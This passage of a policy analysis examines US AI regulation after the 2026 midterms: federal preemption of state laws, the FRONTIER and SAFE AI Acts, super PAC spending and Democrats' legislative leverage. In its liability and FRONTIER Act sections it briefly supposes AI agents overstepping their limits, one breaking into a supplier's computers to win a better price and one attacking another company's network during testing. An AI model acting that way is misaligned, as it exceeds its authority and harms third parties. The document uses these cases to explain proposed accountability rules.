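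California set stricter car emissions rules under the federal Clean Air Act, and more than a dozen states adopted them. Alvarez cites this as a good model, in which federal law sets a floor and states can go further. A supporter of a national ceiling could cite the same history as a warning about a large state's influence.

### Competition with China

Leading the Future, the largest industry-backed campaign network, opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). These objections mainly support light rules. Fifty state rules that delayed no models would hold American companies back less than one national rule that delayed every model by six months.

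California's and New York's frontier laws mostly require disclosure, so they are unlikely to delay a model for long. Requiring government approval before release could delay models much longer. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission who favors light regulation, argues that approval would also create "a false sense of security", because laboratory tests can reveal only so much about a technology with so many uses. His comments appear in an article on the website of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, warns in the same article that companies need to keep monitoring models after release, so even some supporters of stricter rules have doubts about relying on pre-approval.

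### The case for leaving states free

Defenders of state laws point to Congress's record. In September 2026, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do. Congress has acted on narrow problems. In 2025 it criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But it has passed no general law on AI safety or data privacy.

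Alvarez partly blames technology companies for the patchwork of state laws that they now want Congress to remove. The companies have often opposed federal privacy bills that would have replaced those laws.

States have moved faster on specific harms. Alvarez's examples include a Utah law extending the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images, and bans in Minnesota and Texas on political deepfakes shortly before elections. New Hampshire and Oregon stopped police from using real-time biometric surveillance without a warrant. Alvarez thinks AI changes too quickly for a long freeze on new laws to be safe. A ten-year ban imposed in 2015 would have stopped states from responding to chatbots and realistic deepfakes.

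Colorado offers some support for the claim that states can correct their mistakes. It postponed its law on algorithmic discrimination and then replaced it with a milder one. Congress would find it harder to correct a federal law because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold. But critics of state regulation can also cite Colorado, because companies there had to prepare for rules that never took effect. Other states therefore learned little about how those rules would have worked.

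The best argument for state laws is that preemption could leave a gap. If Congress forbids states to require injury reports and creates no federal duty, no regulator will automatically learn that a chatbot has hurt someone. Senator Ted Cruz's 2025 proposals could have widened this gap. Besides the moratorium on state laws, he proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would have let the government suspend federal rules that AI companies said were holding them back.

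Supporters of light regulation reply that general laws still apply. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. They relied on consumer-protection law, as in an earlier case against Meta (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Existing law therefore gives states some basis to sue. But attorneys general can usually sue only after they learn of a harm, and harms are easier to discover when companies have to report them.

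Preemption can also be narrow. Supporters often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states from taxing internet access. Alvarez praises it for covering one well-defined activity and having an end date, but Congress kept renewing the ban after passing it in 1998 and made it permanent in 2016.

The evidence supports uniform rules more strongly than light ones. When states use different definitions, forms and audits, companies waste effort without making anyone safer. A federal law could remove that waste while keeping the duties that state laws impose. Supporters of light rules have not shown that the main state laws are expensive or that they slow AI development. Their opponents cannot yet show that these laws prevent much harm, but they don't need to show that to object to removing the laws without replacing them.

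### Where the main groups stand

The White House's position has changed. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome" rules but leaving alone "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", the Cato Institute reports. Under that plan, a state could keep its own light rules without losing funding. By November 2025, President Trump was demanding a single federal standard. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that he has since pushed to preempt "cumbersome" state laws.

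Large AI companies, including OpenAI, and their trade associations asked for preemption in their submissions to that plan, according to Alvarez. Amazon told the Wall Street Journal that consistent federal standards would help promote "secure, fair development of AI". Supporters of strict national rules could also agree with that statement.

Anthropic wants national rules too, but with more duties. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025 and called for a federal transparency standard that could replace state laws. In 2026 the company asked for "flexible regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

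In May 2025, forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to defend the states' powers and oppose the moratorium. They only had to agree that states should be able to decide how strict AI rules should be, not on how strict to make them.

Republicans are divided on both questions, much as they were in 2025. Cruz and the party's pro-industry wing have generally wanted light national rules, which many governors and populists resist. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, from November 2025, described anger at AI that was growing faster than many in either party had expected. In June 2026, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia won his race after defying the Trump administration on AI safety, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

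| Group | One national rule? | How strict? |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Yes, with exceptions such as child safety | Light |
| Leading the Future | Yes | Light |
| Anthropic | Yes, if it includes real federal duties | Stricter |
| Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act | Yes, on catastrophic risk | Stricter |
| Center for American Progress | A federal floor, with states free to go further | Stricter |
| Attorneys general who opposed the moratorium | No ban on state laws | Varies by state |
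| Pro-industry Republicans | Yes | Light |
| Populist Republicans and many Republican governors | No, or only with federal protections in return | Divided |

Leading the Future might dispute its place in this table, since Axios reports that the network says it wants a national framework with strong guardrails. But *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as light regulation under a single national rulebook that overrides state laws.

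### What polls and ballot measures show

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had played a crucial or major part in how they voted, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups competing over AI policy. The guide doesn't give the question's exact wording or the sample size. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites the same percentage but notes that more people named other factors, including corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war.

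Even taken at face value, the figure does not show what voters wanted done. The question combined AI with data centers, so it would have counted voters worried mainly about their electricity bills. A voter who thought Democrats would regulate AI too heavily could also have called the issue a major factor. A voter who wanted strict rules might have been happy for Congress to write them.

The news site Transformer headlined another poll "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". Wanting a slowdown is a view about how strict policy should be, and people can hold it whether they prefer federal or state rules.

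Ballot measures are better evidence, because people were voting on actual proposals. According to Gage, voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, all except the one in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost half the measures were in Ohio. The votes show strong local opposition to building data centers, which use land, water and power, but not what those voters think about safety reports for AI models. The places that held votes were also probably those where opposition was already strong.

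Representative Lori Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms. But she also sponsored the two House proposals that would override some state laws, so she does not take the result as a mandate to leave regulation to the states. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also expects stronger AI laws but doubts that AI decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

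### Campaign spending on AI

Much of the money in the 2026 campaign came from super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan cites a count by the technology writer Molly White, who found that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage, using a different tracker, puts the total at $72.3 million, of which groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million and the industry side spent $27.9 million.

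| Network | Main backers | Aim | General election results, according to Gage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Light rules and one national law | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding safety rules for frontier developers | Four named Democrats won; one of five named Republicans won |
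| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Limits on the industry's political power | All 11 targets lost, counting one candidate twice |

Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, but the donation may have paid for less campaigning than the amount suggests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections.

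Success rates depend heavily on which races a group enters. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to CNBC. All but one of the candidates backed by Public First had also won. Two networks with opposing aims could both do this well because they often backed favorites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, a network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

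The AI networks took few such risks in November. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future may also have been saving money, since it finished with more than $20 million left.

Among competitive general election races, the industry spent the most in South Carolina, where estimates of its support for the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Gage counts three competitive defeats for Leading the Future, while Hashim counts only this one. The counts may differ because some of the money went to primaries. In North Carolina, for example, the network spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's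 primary campaign (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

Public First's results show how hard it is to separate the effect of AI policy from the effect of party. The network promoted AI safety through candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI safety, its Republicans should have done better. The results of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are also hard to interpret, because nine of the ten candidates they opposed were Republicans in a year of large Democratic gains. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so the national swing cannot explain his defeat.

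A primary removes the difference between parties, but the most expensive one was not a clear test either, because the top two candidates both supported state regulation. In New York's 12th District, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law (WYSU, 2026). Lasher had also been expected to win and benefited from $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg (Fortune, 2026).

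The spending may matter more for its effect on politicians than for what it shows about voters. Leading the Future wanted to make legislators afraid to regulate AI. Calvin said on Encode AI's website that after the Bores race, politicians did not seem particularly afraid of the network. Hashim expects its defeat in South Carolina to reduce that fear further. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

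## What could Democrats change from January 2027?

From January, Democrats will choose which AI bills reach a vote, but Trump can use his veto to keep federal duties light until 2029. A December preemption law would mainly restrict the states, whose laws he cannot veto.

Several states plan to do more. Trahan wrote on 1 December that California would soon certify independent evaluators of frontier AI companies and that New York's governor wanted to build on the RAISE Act. Legislators in Massachusetts and elsewhere were asking how far they could go. A broad federal limit on state AI rules could stop all of this. It would also rule out what House Democrats now propose for 2027, a federal minimum standard that states could exceed.

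### Electricity, testing and liability

Within days of the election, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne republished, Democrats were planning bills to protect consumers from higher electricity costs caused by data centers, require independent tests of advanced AI systems, and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. Technology shares fell sharply that week, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development.

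Chuck Schumer, who will probably become Senate majority leader, named electricity costs among his priorities two days after the election. Congress has limited control over household bills, because state regulators set most retail electricity prices. But it could use its authority over the interstate grid, for example to make data centers pay for the power lines they need. A December law overriding state rules on AI models would hardly affect electricity policy.

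The liability bills address the newer problem of who is responsible when AI systems cause harm. If a company's AI purchasing agent broke into a supplier's computers to get a better price, the supplier could sue the company that used the agent or the one that built it, but each could blame the other or argue that nobody told the agent to do it. Trahan plans a bill clarifying that companies can be responsible when AI systems act harmfully. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Many such lawsuits would rest on state law, so a broad preemption clause could block them.

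### The revised FRONTIER Act

Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a new FRONTIER Act on 19 November. In her release, which Targeted News Service carried, she promised the full text later.

The July bill would have overridden state rules in three areas, including audits and incident reports. The biggest change in the revision would be to make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep or pass stricter ones, such as a shorter reporting deadline or a tougher audit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that the July bill would already have let states help enforce it.

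The revised bill would let independent evaluators work inside the largest AI companies. The July version required only periodic assessments, and a company might train a model and use it internally between assessments. An evaluator inside the company could raise concerns before it decided to do either.

Developers would have to report near misses as well as critical safety incidents. If a model under test began attacking another company's network and an engineer cut the connection in time, the government could learn of the failure before a similar one did damage.

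The government could also order specific corrections, or pause a model, if its developer did not adequately reduce a catastrophic risk. The July bill allowed a suspension only if the danger was imminent. The new power would let officials act earlier but also give them more discretion. Companies would want to know how officials would decide what is adequate and how quickly a court could review an order.

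The revision would also create an Office of AI Security. Trahan says she is responding to months of feedback and to new risks such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

Trahan writes that requirements like those in the July bill "once felt like the best we could hope for" from a Republican Congress and are now the least Democrats should expect. But that bill had three Republican sponsors, and Trahan presents the revision as her own. It is uncertain whether Jay Obernolte, the lead Republican, accepts the changes. His office had promoted the July bill as a national framework, and a floor that states can exceed gives up much of the uniformity such a framework offers.

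Trahan also argues that state rules have not ended America's lead over China, since many top AI companies remain in California almost a year after its frontier law took effect. This is some evidence that disclosure rules do not drive companies away, but much weaker evidence that embedded evaluators or orders to pause a model would not.

### The SAFE AI Act

On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Violations would bring civil penalties. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking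 advice on the text.

Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy likewise wants to leave "room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Her support shows how a floor could attract Republicans who do not want strict AI rules but want states to keep their powers. Democrats will need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and the most likely may include those who object to the federal government overruling their governors.

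| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, November | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules | Ceiling in three areas | Floor | Floor |
| Outside checks | Yearly auditor for large companies; licensed assessor as well for the largest | Evaluators with embedded access to the largest companies | Outside review |
| Reports to government | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents and near misses | Incidents |
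| When government could stop a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately | Serious and immediate danger |
| Republican support | Three sponsors | Uncertain | Maloy |

Safety and consumer groups want a federal floor too. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a joint letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September. The signatories asked for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

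*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a plan that circulated in November, shows what government-written standards might look like. Federal agencies would have six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. Companies would have less freedom to decide which models are dangerous, but the agencies would first have to agree on how to measure the danger.

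### Who should write the law?

Senate Democrats were debating in November how to establish AI guardrails quickly, and one senator proposed a select committee, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Such a committee, which a chamber creates for a particular subject or purpose, could bring together members of the committees whose rivalry helped stall AI bills in the outgoing Congress.

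An AI committee's value would depend on its powers. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence can write bills and examine nominees. The House committee on climate change that Democrats created in 2019 could neither write legislation nor issue subpoenas, so it mainly held hearings and published recommendations. If an AI committee were limited to hearings and recommendations, the existing committees would still have to agree on a bill. If it could write bills, the chairs of those committees would have to give up some control over a subject many of them want. Creating the committee would not require Trump's signature, but Republican senators could filibuster the resolution and bargain over its terms.

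Several Democrats have a claim to lead on AI legislation. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on catastrophic AI risks in October. Amy Klobuchar helped lead the Senate's bipartisan talks. Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Zoe Lofgren of California wants to chair the House Science Committee. The July FRONTIER Act went to both House committees, so either could delay a similar bill.

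Democrats also differ on who should enforce the rules. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies. The July FRONTIER Act relied on the Commerce Department instead. Using an existing department would be quicker, but Trump's appointees would run it until 2029.

These differences need not prevent cooperation. Trahan and Beyer are promoting separate proposals, but in September they jointly pressed House leaders to act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

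### What Democrats can do without Trump

Committee chairs don't need the president's approval to hold hearings or issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over records. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX about their security practices and any unintended actions by their AI tools. They could not make the companies answer while in the minority, but they could if they became committee chairs. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath, which would expose them to perjury charges if they knowingly lied.

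Subpoenas usually work better against companies than against the administration. If a witness refuses to comply, the House or Senate can hold the witness in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department. Trump's Justice Department might prosecute an AI executive, but it probably wouldn't prosecute a Trump official. Congress can also ask a court to enforce some subpoenas, but a dispute with the executive branch can last for years.

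The administration has refused to explain how officials use their early access to new AI models, and Democrats may want to find out. A committee could subpoena the Commerce Department, but it could face a long court fight. It could also subpoena the AI companies for their records of what officials asked them to change. The companies might hesitate to anger officials who can hold back their next model, but they could say the subpoena left them no choice.

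Committees could also examine how well the White House Accord works. In the spring, they could demand the outside auditors' findings and question board members about problems their companies had not fixed. Companies would then find it harder to ignore a critical audit, though this would add no penalties to the Accord.

The Senate can also reject the president's nominees by a simple majority. If the post of commerce secretary became vacant, Democrats could refuse to confirm a successor until the administration answered their questions about AI.

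### How must-pass bills create leverage

Democrats need Trump's signature, or enough Republicans to override his veto, to create new duties, repeal a law, restrict how agencies spend their money or pass a statute protecting state laws. In March, House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to ensure that states could adopt AI safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. If it passed as a standalone bill, Trump could veto it with little political damage.

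A clause in a funding bill would be harder for him to refuse. Democrats could fund the Justice Department on condition that it spend nothing on lawsuits against state AI laws:

1. The House passes the funding bill with the condition in it. Democrats have enough votes to do this alone.
2. In the Senate, at least four Republicans join Democrats to end debate. They may dislike the condition but want the rest of the bill.
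3. Trump signs or vetoes the whole bill. He cannot remove the condition, because the Supreme Court struck down a law allowing presidents to cancel individual items in 1998.
4. If he vetoes the bill and existing funding runs out, the agencies it covers partly shut down until the two sides agree.

The condition would normally last only as long as the funding, so Democrats would have to win it again in the next bill. They could also offer Trump something he wants, such as part of the extra $350 billion he sought for defense.

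Trump has resisted this kind of pressure before. From December 2018 to January 2019, he let much of the government close for 35 days because Congress would not pay for a border wall, then accepted a temporary funding bill without the wall money. In December 2020 he vetoed the defense bill, partly because it did not repeal the law protecting websites from liability for what users post. Congress overrode him, 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. More than 100 House Republicans voted against him, but they were defending a military bill, and fewer might oppose him over an AI rule.

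A shutdown would also put pressure on Democrats, who would have to explain why AI lawsuits justified closing federal offices. An AI clause is therefore most likely to become law if Trump wants the rest of the bill and the clause requires only a small concession from him. He might accept more money for government testing of AI models, since his administration has sought early access to them.

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, raised the possibility of adding AI rules to annual must-pass bills. He told Reuters that the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". Democrats may get their first opportunity to add such rules early in 2027 if the December stopgap funding bill covers only a short period. Otherwise, they may have to wait for the funding bills due by 1 October or the next defense bill.

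### A December ceiling compared with no law

The lame-duck session could end with Trump signing a light federal law that gives chatbot companies 30 days to report serious injuries and forbids states to demand more. It could also end with Congress passing nothing.

| | Ceiling signed in December | No law |
|---|---|---|
| What states may do | Enforce general laws and any rules that a carve-out protects | Keep a three-day reporting rule and adopt stricter ones, unless a court blocks them |
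| What Democrats must win | Four Republican senators and Trump's signature to restore the three-day rule | Nothing to keep the three-day rule; the same votes to create a federal duty |
| What Trump can refuse | Repeal of the ceiling and stricter federal duties | Any new federal duty |
| What happens if Congress does nothing more | The 30-day limit applies everywhere | Reporting duties vary by state |

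**With a ceiling**, a state that requires reports within three days can no longer enforce that deadline. Suppose Democrats hold hearings in the spring and find that companies often wait the full 30 days. The House votes to let states set shorter deadlines, and four Republican senators help Democrats pass the bill. Trump vetoes it, so the 30-day limit remains. Democrats can attach the change to a funding bill, but then they risk a shutdown to restore a power that states had in November. If the ceiling has an end date, they can also wait for it to expire.

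**If no federal law has passed**, the three-day rule is still in force on 3 January, and Democrats need no votes to keep it. The same hearings might persuade other states to copy the rule. If Congress then passes a 30-day federal floor, Trump can veto it, but companies in the stricter states would still have to report within three days. Companies in states without a rule would have no specific reporting duty. Trump can use his veto to keep federal law light, but not to create a light national rule.

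### Can Republicans get better terms by waiting?

The Cato Institute's Londono argues that Trump's veto power gives the new Congress a chance to pass light-touch regulation that addresses the main concerns about AI without sacrificing innovation. This is plausible for federal duties, because Democrats would have to soften their bills to get them signed.

The argument is weaker on state law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Cantwell's framework, Londono (2026) also insisted that a federal law must preempt state rules to benefit consumers and industry. Trump's veto gives Democrats no reason to agree to that. If Congress passes nothing in December, Democrats can keep state laws by refusing preemption, so they will expect substantial federal duties in exchange for it. A bill in July combined preemption in three areas with audits, heavy fines and emergency powers in exchange.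 Trahan has since proposed strengthening the duties and dropping the preemption.

A lighter deal is still possible. Congress could extend California's and New York's disclosure rules to the whole country and override state rules only on the same subjects. Large companies would get a single set of forms and deadlines without many new duties. Democrats would get federal enforcement and coverage in every state, but they would have to bar states from tightening those rules. The groups behind the September letter would probably object, and Trump might still consider the duties too heavy.

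A ceiling signed in December would make Londono's compromise less likely, because Republicans would already have a light national rule and little reason to offer new duties in 2027. Democrats would have to find something outside AI policy that Trump wanted badly enough to reopen the law.

This is a reason for Republicans to settle the matter now, while they control the agenda in both houses. But they still need seven Democratic senators, and a Democrat who wants strict rules would prefer no law to one that caps regulation at a light level. The terms Republicans most want are therefore unlikely to win enough votes. Senator Cruz's interest in talks in 2027 suggests that he, at least, sees some prospect of a deal later.

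A serious AI accident could lead both parties to reconsider their positions on AI regulation. Mills thought a crisis might build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition to it. States could respond while Congress was still debating, unless a federal ceiling forced them to wait for Congress to act. A December law setting that ceiling would therefore be most valuable to supporters of light regulation if public opinion turned further against them.

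Democrats also take a risk by waiting. If they reject every bill that Trump would sign, people in states without AI laws may have no AI-specific protection until at least 2029. Trahan argues that people will face the dangers before the next presidential election. Democrats who share that concern have the most reason to accept a lighter federal law in 2027, as long as states with stricter rules can keep them.
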